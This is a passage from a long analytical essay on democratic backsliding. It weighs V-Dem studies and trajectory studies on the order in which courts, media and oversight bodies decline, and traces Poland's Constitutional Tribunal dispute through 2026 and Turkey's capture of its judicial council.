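The researchers discarded elapsed time because the same process can take one year in one country and ten in another. Suppose nothing changed for a decade after year 2 in the invented example. Merging the identical years would leave the same four states and the same scores, so executive oversight would rank first whether the media followed after one year or eleven.

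The study's most serious limitation for someone who relies on several oversight bodies is that its scores do not show how long the next body will last.

The check that kept every country-year also produces only a ranking, with no estimate of the time between two falls. It gives long, stable periods more weight, and breakdown and survival cases remain similar, with a coefficient of 0.89.

#### Bodies that were weak from the start

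A second difficulty is that the method compares the indicators' levels, not how much they changed. If executive oversight in the invented country had been at 1 in all four years, years 1 and 2 would be identical and merge, leaving three states. Executive oversight would be below media freedom in two of these states and below election commission autonomy in all three. It would again score 2 and rank as the earliest decliner, even though it never declined.

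This error is possible in the actual data. Across the states in the study, executive oversight has the lowest average of the 31 indicators, at 2.06 out of 4. The next lowest are harassment of journalists (2.13), legislative investigation (2.14), public engagement in policy debates (2.16) and government censorship (2.32). The same five indicators have the highest scores in the breakdown cases. Either an early fall or a low starting point could produce a low average, and many democracies have auditors and prosecutors who seldom challenge the government even when there is no backsliding.

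The same problem affects the other end of the ranking. Suffrage averages 3.95 and multiparty elections 3.94. Modern governments that undermine democracy rarely take away the vote or abolish rival parties, so these indicators stay near the top of the scale. When they are ranked last to decline, they have often hardly declined at all.

Sato and colleagues did compare the indicators' starting values in third-wave episodes with those in earlier ones, and found no substantial difference. Diagonal accountability even started somewhat higher in the third wave. This supports their conclusion that the order changed between the two periods, because different starting points do not seem to explain the change. But the ranking itself requires executive oversight and media freedom to have started at the same level within the same episode, and this comparison does not show that they did.

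Edgell and colleagues had already warned that the scales of different indicators may not correspond well. An expert's score of 2 for executive oversight means that an investigation is about as likely as not, while a 2 for harassment of journalists describes something different. They therefore treated the raw comparisons cautiously and gave more weight to whether the ranking was similar across groups of episodes. By the same logic, the best-supported results in the 2022 study are comparisons between groups, such as the finding that high courts have fallen earlier since 1994.

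Four of the five researchers behind the ordering study have since helped develop an alternative to pairwise domination analysis. *Chains in episodes of democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the older method for comparing levels and for pooling episodes in a way that can hide differences between countries. The new method, Analysis of Chains, subtracts each indicator's value in the year before the episode, then compares the changes within each episode and links them into sequences of three or more. In Bahrain between 2000 and 2003, for example, the media became more critical of the government, then censorship eased, and then civil society organizations gained more freedom to operate.

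Under this method, a body whose score stayed at 1 would show a change of zero and could not be mistaken for an early decliner. But an indicator can still rank ahead of another because it changed more rather than sooner. Morrison and colleagues applied the method to 377 episodes of liberalization in autocracies, so their results do not yet establish the order in which democracies lose their institutions. They again found little connection between the order of change and whether a country became a democracy.

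### The case for the media and civil society going first

*State of the world 2020* (Hellmeier, Cole and colleagues, 2021), a rival account also from V-Dem, compared eight of the most pronounced cases of autocratization between 2010 and 2020. According to Sato and colleagues' summary, governments typically repressed the media, academic freedom and civil society before they tried to change formal institutions such as elections.

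V-Dem (2021) described the same sequence in its annual Democracy Report, using the ten countries with the largest declines over the decade, including Poland, Hungary, Turkey, Brazil and India. Leaders first restrict the media, universities and civil society. They stir up polarization by showing contempt for opponents and spreading false information, and they attack elections and "other formal institutions" only later.

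India is the report's main illustration. Its rating for government censorship fell from 3.5 out of 4 before Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014 to about 1.5 in 2020. The government used laws on sedition, defamation and counterterrorism against critics, and rules on foreign funding against civil society organizations. Yet the autonomy of India's election commission was among the indicators that fell most, and V-Dem dates the severe part of that decline from around 2013. At least one formal institution was therefore weakening at about the same time as the press.

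Part of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. The 2021 report selected indicators that tended to fall "first and ultimately the most", which combines the timing of a decline with its size. An indicator that fell by two points over eight years would stand out more than one that fell by half a point in the first year. The report also chose its ten countries because their declines were large, and some had not broken down. Sato and colleagues studied completed episodes across the whole century, but used indicator levels. Neither approach records when a government captured a court or closed a newspaper.

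The two accounts also conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both put the decline in election quality late in the order. They disagree about whether courts, auditors and legislatures weaken before or after the press, but the individual scores for these are close. In the third wave, censorship scored 15, high court independence 18 and executive oversight 20. Hungary would be hard to place in either account, because Fidesz used its early laws to attack the judiciary, the prosecutor's office and the media at once, and yearly data could put any of them first.

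### How often each body declines

V-Dem's most recent annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), returns to the media-first view, calling freedom of expression often the first "domino" to fall. The remark comes in a discussion of the indicators that worsened in the most countries between 2015 and 2025. These country counts show how common such declines are, but not which indicator fell first or whether one decline caused another, as the domino image implies.

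Nord and colleagues also counted declines in the 44 countries that were in an autocratization episode in 2025. They counted an indicator as having declined if it was at least half a point lower in 2025 than at the start of the country's episode, usually on a scale from 0 to 4, and the uncertainty intervals did not overlap.

| Indicator | Countries with a substantial decline, out of 44 |
|---|---|
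| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organizations | 30 |
| Freedom of academic and cultural expression | 28 |
| Election commission autonomy | 25 |
| Rigorous and impartial public administration | 21 |
| Legislative investigation of the government | 20 |
| Executive oversight | 19 |

No indicator of court independence was among the top 20. The last indicator on that list had declined in 18 countries, so high court and lower court independence can each have met the test for decline in at most 18.

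A lower count of declines for courts than for the media doesn't show that courts fall late. Suppose the government censors the press in ten countries and captures the high court in only four of them, each time a year before the censorship begins. Media decline would be more common, but the court would have fallen first in all four countries where it fell. A kind of decline can also be common and always come last.

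The way V-Dem selects the 44 countries also explains some of the high count for censorship. The electoral democracy index that defines an episode covers freedom of expression but not courts or audit offices, so a country whose press stayed free would need large losses elsewhere in the index to appear on the list.

Starting points also matter here, because 16 of the 44 countries were already autocracies when their current episode began. Where the government already controlled the courts, judicial independence may have had less than half a point left to fall. The group also includes countries under military rule, such as Burkina Faso and Niger, where a sequence of attacks by an elected leader does not apply.

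Election commission autonomy declined substantially in 25 countries and executive oversight in 19, so at least six countries had a substantial decline in the commission's autonomy without one in executive oversight. The number of countries with both declines is unknown and could be anywhere from none to 19. The test may also have missed a smaller or more uncertain decline in executive oversight in some of those six. Still, the counts are hard to reconcile with a rule that the two always fall together within an episode, or that a clear fall in executive oversight must come before a fall in the commission's autonomy.

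### Long experience of democracy

A leader's best first target may depend on how well established the institutions are. Packing courts with a long record of independence may be harder than harassing newspapers. Sato and colleagues therefore expected the media and civil society to decline earlier in countries with more democratic experience. They divided the episodes at the average level of "democratic stock", a measure of a country's accumulated experience of democracy, and calculated scores separately for each group.

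| Indicator | More democratic experience | Less democratic experience |
|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 21 | 19 |
| Government censorship of the media | 16 | 14 |
| Freedom of academic and cultural expression | 13 | 0 |
| High court independence | 10 | 16 |
| Lower court independence | 9 | 18 |
| Repression of civil society | 5 | −6 |
| Election commission autonomy | 1 | 5 |

The results mostly match the expectation. In countries with more experience of democracy, pressure on academics and civil society ranked earlier and the decline of the courts ranked later. High court independence declined before censorship rose in the less experienced group, and afterward in the more experienced group. The state-first and media-first accounts could therefore each be right about different countries. Executive oversight declined early in both groups, so the protection that experience seems to give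 courts did not extend to auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen as V-Dem measures them.

Starting levels are a particular problem here because courts in experienced democracies probably begin with higher independence ratings, and the method would rank them as later decliners for that reason alone. The check on starting values cannot rule this out, since it compared waves rather than countries with more and less democratic experience.

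The label "more democratic experience" also covers a wide range, since it means only a score above the sample's average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group includes occupied Norway and the Netherlands as well as Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, India and the Philippines. Nine episodes, including Hungary's and El Salvador's, dropped out because they lacked data on democratic experience. The more experienced group has only ten episodes in the third wave. Sato and colleagues found the same general pattern there but considered the sample too small for a detailed analysis.

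Long experience of democracy does not guarantee that a government will start with the institutions that are easier to weaken. According to Nord and colleagues, the United States had the largest fall in executive oversight of any country in 2025, while its elections remained largely unaffected. Researchers who group countries by their whole trajectories have also reported that an average order can combine several different paths.

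## The view that there is no common pattern: trajectory studies and Poland

If half the countries in a sample lost their courts first and the other half lost their press first, the pooled data would show courts and press falling at nearly the same time, which happened in none of the countries. Some researchers therefore compare countries' whole histories and group similar ones together. They have found no universal template for backsliding. Poland, where most of the steps can be dated, supports this finding. Its ruling party attacked several oversight bodies within three months of taking office, reached others only at the end of 2017, and never controlled the ombudsman.

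### Comparing whole histories

In *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, Wunsch and Blanchard (2022) followed 79 countries that became democracies from 1974 onward, each from its first transition until 2020. They sorted 24 V-Dem variables into vertical, diagonal and horizontal safeguards, much like V-Dem's three kinds of accountability. Their vertical safeguards include turnout, and their horizontal ones are an independent parliament and independent courts.

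Each country gets one label per safeguard per year. For the horizontal safeguards, courts and parliament, the labels "weak", "intermediary" and "strong" describe how developed they are when the government is not attacking them. "Weak judiciary", "weak parliament" and "dismantled" apply to years when the government is attacking them. The labels therefore distinguish a court that was never strong from one that a government has weakened. The V-Dem ordering study could not make this distinction because it compared levels.

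Wunsch and Blanchard measured how alike two countries' histories are using optimal matching, a technique sociologists developed for comparing careers. An algorithm turns one country's sequence of labels into the other's by inserting, deleting or replacing labels. Each change has a weight, and the lowest possible total weight is the distance between the two countries.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Country C |
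|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 2 | Strong | Weak judiciary | Strong |
| 3 | Weak judiciary | Dismantled | Strong |
| 4 | Dismantled | Dismantled | Strong |
| 5 | Dismantled | Dismantled | Strong |

If every replacement counts as 1, the distance between A and B is 2, because only years 2 and 3 differ. The distance between A and C is 3, and between B and C it is 4. A and B are the closest pair, which makes sense because the same thing happened in both, a year apart.

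The real calculation compares changes between labels instead of the labels themselves, so that it picks up backsliding more than long stretches without change. It adjusts for the length of each history, because Tunisia had been a democracy for only 10 years and Nicaragua for 33. It also counts a replacement as a smaller difference if it mirrors a common change in the data than if it mirrors a rare one.

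A clustering algorithm then merged the most similar countries. The statistics suggested six to eight groups, and Wunsch and Blanchard chose eight because the extra groups separated different kinds of backsliding.

| Group | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic stagnation | Stable | All three kinds of safeguard stayed weak |
| Weak electoral democracies | Stable | Elections were sound but other safeguards stayed weak (Solomon Islands, Dominican Republic, Suriname) |
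| Electoral democracies with weak parliaments | Stable | Middling democracies with a persistently weak parliament (São Tomé and Príncipe) |
| Hollowing democracies | Stable | Strong freedoms but falling turnout (three countries in Southern Europe) |
| Democratic reversal | Backsliding | All three kinds ended up weak, often after early progress (Serbia, Georgia) |
| Backsliding on diagonal safeguards | Backsliding | The media and civic freedoms declined while elections, courts and parliament mostly held (eight countries) |
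| Partial backsliding with resilient horizontal safeguards | Backsliding | Freedoms and turnout declined while courts and parliament mostly held (Czechia, Taiwan) |
| Democracies under attack | Backsliding | All three kinds deteriorated (Philippines, Poland) |

The four stable groups contain 35 of the 79 countries. Stable safeguards can still be weak, and the largest of these groups consists of countries whose safeguards never became strong. The other 44 countries are split between groups in which everything declined and groups in which courts and parliament largely survived. This split is the best statistical evidence that oversight bodies do not always fall together.

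Wunsch and Blanchard conclude that the media and civic freedoms are the most vulnerable. Courts and parliaments are more resilient, but where governments do dismantle them, elections tend to deteriorate too. This seems to contradict the V-Dem ordering study, in which checks by other state bodies declined first. The samples may explain much of the difference, since nearly all the episodes in the V-Dem study ended in autocracy. If strong courts help a country avoid that outcome, the sample will contain few countries whose courts stayed strong.

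### What the correlations measure

Before combining the three kinds of safeguard, Wunsch and Blanchard checked how closely their histories were related.

| Pair of safeguards | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Elections with free expression and media | 0.58 |
| Free expression and media with courts and parliament | 0.50 |
| Elections with courts and parliament | 0.47 |

The 79 countries form 3,081 pairs, and each pair has one distance for elections, one for freedoms, and one for courts and parliament. A correlation of 0.47 means that two countries with similar electoral histories also tend to have similar histories of courts and parliament. These figures do not measure the chance or the degree of joint decline.

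Such a correlation can be high even when the falls are far apart. Suppose half the countries lost their free press in year 5 and their courts in year 15, and the other half lost neither. Any two countries would match on both press and courts if they came from the same half, and differ on both if they didn't. The correlation would be perfect, even though the two falls were ten years apart.

The figures are slightly better evidence that courts and elections did not move together everywhere. If they had, countries that were similar on one would almost always be similar on the other, and the correlation should be well above 0.5. But some of the gap comes from the coding, because the labels for elections include turnout, which has no counterpart among the labels for courts. Some of the similarity must come from countries where everything was weak throughout.

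The correlations also leave out most oversight bodies, because the horizontal labels cover courts and parliament but not audit offices, prosecutors, ombudsmen or regulators. Wunsch and Blanchard could therefore call a country's horizontal safeguards resilient even if its audit office had fallen years earlier.

### Serbia and Czechia

Serbia made about a decade of progress on elections, courts and parliament after the fall of Slobodan Milošević in 2000. From 2012 onward, under Aleksandar Vučić, all three kinds of safeguard declined. Wunsch and Blanchard call the decline near-simultaneous. But they also say the attacks on courts and the media "eventually" led to the breakdown of elections, so the term seems to cover a period of years.

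In Czechia, the most typical member of its group, turnout fell and the electoral process weakened somewhat. Freedom of expression and the media began to decline only late in the period, then fell to the lowest category in 2019 and 2020. Courts and parliament stayed at a high level throughout. Brazil is in the same group, but its decline spread to courts or parliament, so the group's name fits some members better than others.

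The Czech contrast is weaker because the data stop in 2020. If governments usually move against the courts a few years after the press, Czechia may have been partway through that sequence when the study ended. Conditions can change quickly, as they did in Tunisia. Its courts and parliament were still strong enough in 2020 for Wunsch and Blanchard to credit them with preventing a full breakdown, but the president had dissolved parliament by the time the article appeared.

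### Four routes to backsliding

A second group of researchers starts from how a leader gains power over the other institutions. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) introduces 15 case studies from a March 2024 special issue of *The ANNALS of the American Academy of Political and Social Science* and identifies four routes to that power.

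The most common route is legislative capture, in which a leader with a disciplined party passes laws that weaken the courts and fills courts and agencies with sympathizers. The examples are India, Turkey, Serbia, Moldova, Hungary and Poland. Riedl and colleagues call the second route plebiscitary override, in which a leader without such a party may appeal to voters in a referendum that overrides the legislature. Hugo Chávez did this in Venezuela when he used a constituent assembly to get around an elected congress. In the third route, an executive power grab, a leader closes or bypasses other institutions by decree. In the fourth, elite collusion, rival elites take turns in office and share its benefits, so power may never concentrate in one leader.

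Which bodies are at risk may depend on the route. Under legislative capture, parliament is the first to stop checking the government, which then endangers any body whose members parliament appoints. An executive power grab can stop a court from sitting without removing its judges. Under elite collusion, an audit office might threaten no party, so nobody would need to capture it.

But the route does not determine whether the bodies fall together. Hungary, Serbia and Poland all took the legislative route, yet they lost their oversight bodies at different speeds and to different degrees. The categories also vary between studies. Dean (2024), in *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations*, reports that Riedl, McCoy and Roberts had sorted 38 cases into a different set of four categories for a separate study. That set treated executive aggrandizement as a single route and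 had a separate category for resilience and recovery.

### Poland from 2015 to 2023

In October 2015 the right-wing Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. It could pass ordinary laws but, unlike Fidesz in Hungary, lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Wunsch and Blanchard place Poland among the democracies under attack and describe a swift and comprehensive decline after a long period of strength. The record of individual bodies is less uniform. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Reasoned Proposal in Accordance with Article 7(1)* (2017), which asked EU governments to declare that Poland risked a serious breach of the rule of law.

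| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 8, 2015 | The outgoing parliament elects five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal |
| December 2, 2015 | The new parliament, having annulled those elections, elects five judges of its own |
| December 30, 2015 | A media law gives a government minister the power to appoint the heads of public television and radio |
| January 28, 2016 | A new law on prosecutors makes the justice minister prosecutor general as well |
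| March 9, 2016 | The Tribunal strikes down a law on its own procedures, and the government does not publish the judgment |
| End of 2016 | Julia Przyłębska, elected by the new parliament, becomes head of the Tribunal |
| August 12, 2017 | A law on the ordinary courts takes effect |
| December 20, 2017 | President Andrzej Duda signs laws on the Supreme Court and the judicial council |

The last date is from European Sources Online's *Rule of Law*. Timmermans (2017) said in *Opening remarks of First Vice-President Frans Timmermans* that by then parliament had adopted 13 laws in two years that endangered judicial independence. The laws affected the Tribunal, the Supreme Court, the ordinary courts, the judicial council, the prosecution service and the school that trains judges.

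#### The unpublished judgments

The outgoing parliament gave Law and Justice an opening by overreaching. In October 2015 it filled five seats on the Tribunal, two of which would not fall vacant until December, after its term had ended. On December 3 the Tribunal ruled that the other three elections were valid, that these two were not, and that the president had to swear in validly elected judges immediately. President Duda never swore in the three. He had sworn in the new parliament's choices instead, and Poles came to call the judges who took the three disputed seats *dublerzy*, or understudies.

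Later that month parliament passed a law requiring more judges to hear each case and a two-thirds majority for judgments. The Venice Commission thought these rules together would make the Tribunal ineffective. The Tribunal struck the law down in March 2016. The government objected that too few judges had taken part under the rules of the law being reviewed. Only 12 lawfully appointed judges were then in office, because the president would not swear in the other three.

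The Tribunal's judgments take effect when the government publishes them in the official journal, so the government could block a judgment by not publishing it. In April 2016 the Supreme Court's judges resolved that the Tribunal's rulings were valid even without publication, but the government did not change its position. That August it published 21 of the Tribunal's judgments from the spring and summer, but withheld the two from March and August that struck down laws on the Tribunal itself.

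This selectiveness fits the idea that a government neutralizes a court partly to stop it from undoing other attacks. It also shows how bypassing a court can lead to capturing it. Unlike Fidesz, Law and Justice could not amend the constitution after every defeat, so it ignored the judgments that protected the Tribunal and filled seats as they came free. About a year after the first disputed election of judges, it had chosen the Tribunal's head. That was faster than Fidesz's capture of the Hungarian court, though the two endpoints are not quite the same.

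The Tribunal's later record suggests that its capture was extensive. Two ruling-party politicians moved straight from the Sejm to its bench in December 2019, according to Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026), and the Tribunal issued contentious rulings on abortion in 2020 and on the primacy of national over EU law in 2021.

#### Media, prosecutors and judges

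Law and Justice moved against public broadcasting and the prosecution service while the fight over the Tribunal continued. The media law ended the broadcasting regulator's central role in choosing the heads of public broadcasting. The regulator kept its other duties, so this was closer to bypass than to capture. The law on prosecutors went further by putting every prosecutor in the country under the command of one member of the government.

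The laws on the judicial council and the Supreme Court came almost two years later. The council nominates judges, and judges had chosen 15 of its 25 members. The first law let the Sejm choose those 15 instead. The second lowered the retirement age on the Supreme Court and created new chambers, whose judges the reshaped council would nominate. Capturing the council thus helped the government capture the Supreme Court, so the two falls were linked by more than a shared cause.

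### The ombudsman and the audit chief

The outgoing parliament chose Adam Bodnar, a human rights lawyer, as ombudsman for a five-year term that began in September 2015, a few weeks before the election. He remained independent until he left office, criticizing the new government's laws and challenging them in court throughout.

Bodnar's departure shows how a captured body can be used against an independent one, and the limits of that power. His term ended in September 2020. The law kept him in office until parliament chose a successor, but the Sejm and the Senate could not agree on one. In April 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the law allowing him to stay was unconstitutional, and he left in July. Law and Justice still needed the consent of the opposition-controlled Senate to replace him. Both chambers finally accepted Marcin Wiącek, a law professor who was not the ruling party's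 first choice.

Marian Banaś also came into conflict with Law and Justice, although he began as its ally. The party chose Banaś, then its finance minister, to head the Supreme Audit Office in August 2019. Within weeks journalists reported on the use of a building he owned in Kraków, and the party's leaders pressed him to resign, but he refused. Anti-corruption officers investigated him, and prosecutors later asked the Sejm to lift his immunity. In May 2021 his office published an audit of the government's preparations for a postal presidential election planned for 2020 but never held. It found that the prime minister had ordered the preparations without a legal basis. Banaś remained in the post until 2025.

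Banaś's case fits poorly with the view that one majority captures every body whose head it appoints. The majority appointed him but could not easily dismiss him, and the appointment gave it little control once he had his own reasons to fight the government. This does not show that the audit office was impartial. An auditor under investigation by the government's prosecutors has a motive to find fault with the government, just as a loyal auditor has a motive not to, so the audit of the postal vote has to be judged on its documentary evidence.

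Neither man appears in the data Wunsch and Blanchard used, because their horizontal labels leave out ombudsmen and auditors. A study of that kind can show that Poland's courts and parliament declined and still miss two of the country's most independent offices. The independence of those offices does not establish whether they changed what the government did.

### Why the captures were spread out

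Law and Justice's lack of a constitutional majority explains much of what happened in Poland. The constitution sets the terms of the ombudsman at five years, the audit chief at six and constitutional judges at nine, so the party could not shorten them as Fidesz could in Hungary. Ordinary law sets judges' retirement ages, however, so a simple majority could try to force out Supreme Court judges by lowering the retirement age.

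The constitution did not protect the Tribunal, because the president could refuse to swear in its judges and the government could refuse to publish its judgments. Criticisms by the ombudsman, Bodnar, did not require an oath or official publication. His office was weaker than the Tribunal, since it could not annul anything, but its work depended less on the government's cooperation.

Terms on the Tribunal are staggered, so only a few seats open at a time, which usually slows a new majority down. The staggered terms delayed Law and Justice by about a year but later worked in its favor, because the judges it had elected stayed on the Tribunal after its government left office.

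The Senate's veto protected the ombudsman's office from late 2019 onward, but not the constitutional court or the audit office. The ombudsman and the audit chief both need the Senate's consent, while the Sejm alone elects constitutional judges. Law and Justice held both chambers until the October 2019 election, and the Senate had approved Banaś as audit chief two months earlier. The audit office's independence came from his quarrel with the party.

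Disagreement within the governing camp partly explains the delay over the courts. In July 2017, during large protests, Duda vetoed the first versions of the laws on the Supreme Court and the judicial council, then signed revised versions five months later.

European courts reversed one important step. In October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the early retirement of Supreme Court judges, and a month later parliament voted to reinstate them. The Supreme Court's new chambers remained. EU institutions later fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying another court order and froze EU funds, as Review of Democracy recounts. European courts took much longer to rule on the Constitutional Tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that a panel including an understudy judge was not a tribunal established by law, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar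 conclusion about the Tribunal in 2025, two years after Law and Justice had left government. These judgments came too late to slow the capture, but they became central to the argument over how to undo it.

### The disputed restoration

A coalition under Donald Tusk took office in December 2023, with Bodnar as justice minister. Early assessments were optimistic. Riedl and colleagues count Poland as a partial recovery, and Nord and colleagues list it among countries that were autocratizing "until recently". Three years on, two groups of judges each claim to lead the Constitutional Tribunal.

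#### Ignoring the Tribunal, then filling it

Tusk's government first tried to repair the Tribunal by law. The Sejm passed a resolution declaring the three understudies' elections flawed, and the justice ministry drafted rules to keep active politicians off the bench. The plan needed the signature of President Duda, who came from the Law and Justice camp. In 2025 that camp's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency, which ended any hope of passing the reform in the ordinary way.

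Meanwhile, the government treated the Tribunal's rulings as not binding and stopped publishing them, as Law and Justice had done in 2016. By November 2026, 85 rulings were unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The government also left vacancies on the Tribunal open at first. V-Dem's rating for compliance with the high court would presumably count this as noncompliance, whether or not the judges were legitimate.

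The government changed course in March 2026, when the Sejm began electing new judges. By September it had chosen eight, a majority of the Tribunal's 15 judges. President Nawrocki refused to take the oaths of five, including Maciej Berek, a former minister close to Tusk, so they held their own ceremonies and sent their oaths to his office. The Tribunal's head, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them take up their seats. In September prosecutors charged Tribunal officials with keeping the new judges out (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges*, 2026).

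On October 30 one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed authority as the longest-serving judge and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Police surrounded the building and stopped Święczkowski at the grounds after his supporters cut through the fence, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). Nawrocki, who was on his way to Senegal, ordered his plane to turn back. Święczkowski and his deputy called the takeover an unlawful and brutal attack in a statement quoted in Euronews' *Prezesi TK wydali oświadczenie. "Bezprawny, brutalny atak władzy"* (2026).

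The legality of what followed depends partly on whether the general assembly had a two-thirds quorum. Korwin-Piotrowska called the assembly, and only the eight new judges came. Critics count all 15 judges, so they say it needed 10. Her supporters leave out the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy, so they count 12 judges and say eight were enough.

#### The two cases

Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, sets out both sides. The government appeals to "transitional justice", the idea that repairing a broken legal order can require exceptional steps. It argues that the understudy judges and the flawed elections of the Tribunal's last two heads tainted the whole body, and that two European courts have confirmed the defect. It says publishing the rulings would let Law and Justice block the new government's laws through judges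 the party had installed. It also argues that the president's role in the judges' oath is ceremonial, so he cannot use it to veto judges whom the Sejm has elected.

Law and Justice and Nawrocki reply that no government may choose which of a constitutional court's rulings to obey. They regard the 2015 elections of judges as a lawful correction of the previous parliament's overreach and say the Tribunal had no power to rule on them. They argue that the constitution requires new judges to take their oath before the president, and that judges who swore it elsewhere have given up their seats. They also object that Berek was recently an active politician, a complaint also made against the Tribunal under Law and Justice.

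The government has a good precedent on the oath. In December 2015, before its capture, the Tribunal held that the president must swear in validly elected judges at once. But it did not hold that judges may swear themselves in when the president refuses, and the three judges whose election it upheld never took their seats.

The government's case against the rulings is strong where one of the three irregularly appointed judges sat on the panel and weaker where none did. The claim that those three judges tainted the entire court is hard to limit, because a future majority could use it to discard the rulings of a court with eight judges whose oaths or election it disputes. Defenders of the government can answer that its refusal to publish rulings differs in substance from the refusal in 2016, when the Tribunal's judges had been lawfully elected. Szczerbiak warns of a lasting "legal dualism" in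 which a court's authority depends on which party one supports.

The dispute over the captured Tribunal has drawn in the Supreme Court, and neither side accepts the authority the other relies on to settle it. On November 18, 2026, the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings take effect without publication, and that only judges who took the oath in the president's presence can issue valid rulings. Its position on publication, which now goes against Tusk, is much the same as the one it took against Law and Justice in 2016. Three chambers adopted the resolution, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026): the civil chamber, the labor and social insurance chamber, and the chamber of extraordinary control and public affairs. Law and Justice created the last of these with the 2017 law. Tusk's justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, who had replaced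 Bodnar, called the resolution invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it.

#### The position in December 2026

The eight new judges met again on December 4 and voted to assign pending cases in alphabetical order by judge's name, with written reasons for any exception (Rzeczpospolita, *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach*, 2026). The rule would make it harder for whoever heads the Tribunal to steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. The judges also declared that much of the earlier practice of choosing panels was illegal.

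The two camps disagree even about the size of the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171 pending cases in early November, while Święczkowski says about 300 are actually unresolved and the rest are still in preliminary review. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026), she also says that Święczkowski decided no citizens' constitutional complaints in 2026.

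Tusk has said he is convinced the Tribunal will now work independently, and that it should rule on abortion, since the president vetoed even a return to the earlier compromise. The new judges have yet to show that they would rule against the majority that elected them, and Law and Justice would have little reason to accept a ruling in that majority's favour.

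## Whether captures spread over a decade count as falling together: Turkey and Venezuela

Whether oversight bodies in Turkey and Venezuela fell together depends largely on the period examined. One political camp has governed each country for more than twenty years, whereas Law and Justice had eight years to take over Poland's oversight bodies. In most single years, the Turkish or Venezuelan government attacked one body while others worked much as before. Over fifteen years, each government brought nearly all of them under its control, and the separate attacks look like one project.

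### How the time window changes the answer

If a court and an audit office each fall at a random moment within the same fifteen years, independently of each other, they will always count as falling together when the window is fifteen years. The chance that they fall within five years of each other is about 56 percent, and the chance that they fall within one year is about 13 percent. A government that stays in office long enough can therefore capture most bodies for unrelated reasons and still appear to have followed a plan.

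Captures that happen years apart can still be linked. A government may need control of the judicial council before it can replace senior judges, and it may need to replace those judges before it can influence an election board drawn from their ranks. If each step takes three years, the election board falls six years after the council, even though one capture led to the next. Deciding whether captures are linked therefore requires both their dates and the record of how each one happened.

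How close together two captures must be to count as falling together also depends on how long someone needs the bodies to stay independent. During a slow takeover, a lawyer who needs an honest answer from two bodies this month may well get it, but someone setting up an arrangement that has to last fifteen years should expect both to be captured in that time.

### Turkey from 2010 to 2026

The Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won its first national election in November 2002. The judges were independent of the government but not friendly to it. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's 11 judges voted to ban the party, one short of the number required. The AKP never had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution alone, but three-fifths of parliament can put an amendment to a referendum. The party amended the constitution this way in 2010 and, with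 an allied party's votes, in 2017.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2010 | Voters approve a larger Constitutional Court and judicial council | Disputed |
| August 17, 2011 | A decree lets ministers supervise independent regulators | Disputed |
| July 2012 | Parliament narrows the audits of the Court of Accounts | Bypass |
| October 12, 2014 | Pro-government candidates win a majority on the judicial council | Capture |
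| July 16, 2016 | The council suspends 2,745 judges and prosecutors | Capture |
| April 16, 2017 | Voters approve a presidential constitution | Capture |
| May 6, 2019 | The election board annuls the opposition's victory in Istanbul | Disputed |
| July 6, 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses the central bank governor | Capture |
| November 8, 2023 | The Court of Cassation refuses to follow the Constitutional Court | Bypass |

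#### The judicial council

The 2010 amendments raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 17. The High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, which appoints, promotes and disciplines judges, grew from 7 members to 22, and ordinary judges and prosecutors gained the right to elect ten of them. Outside observers mostly approved. The European Commission's *Conclusions on Turkey* (2010) called the package "a step in the right direction". In a 2016 resolution quoted in *Opinion on the Suspension of the Second Paragraph of Article 83*, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe still counted the larger role for elected judges among several "positive moves".

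Critics of the government date the capture to the council's first election, in October 2010, when candidates backed by the justice ministry won the elected seats. Many of them had ties to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, then an ally of the AKP. The alliance later collapsed, and in December 2013 prosecutors opened a corruption investigation that reached ministers' families. A government in full control of the council could probably have prevented the investigation. The 2010 election is better described as a joint capture by the AKP and the Gülen movement, and the AKP had to take the council again after they fell out.

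The second attempt began in February 2014, when parliament gave the justice minister more power over the council's staff and internal organization. The Constitutional Court struck down much of the law that April, but the ruling did not reinstate staff who had already lost their posts. Judges and prosecutors voted again in October. The government had put considerable resources into the campaign, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *HSYK Elections and the Future of Judicial Independence in Turkey*, and its supporters won a comfortable majority of the 22 seats.

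Control of the council mattered most after the failed military coup of July 15, 2016. The council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors the next day, and dismissals eventually reached about 4,000, roughly a quarter of the profession. Police also detained two constitutional judges, whom their own court then dismissed. The state of emergency lasted two years and made it much easier to remove people, but it sped up a takeover that was already under way. The government had controlled the council since 2014, and two weeks before the coup parliament had passed a law ending the terms of nearly all the judges on the highest ordinary and administrative courts.

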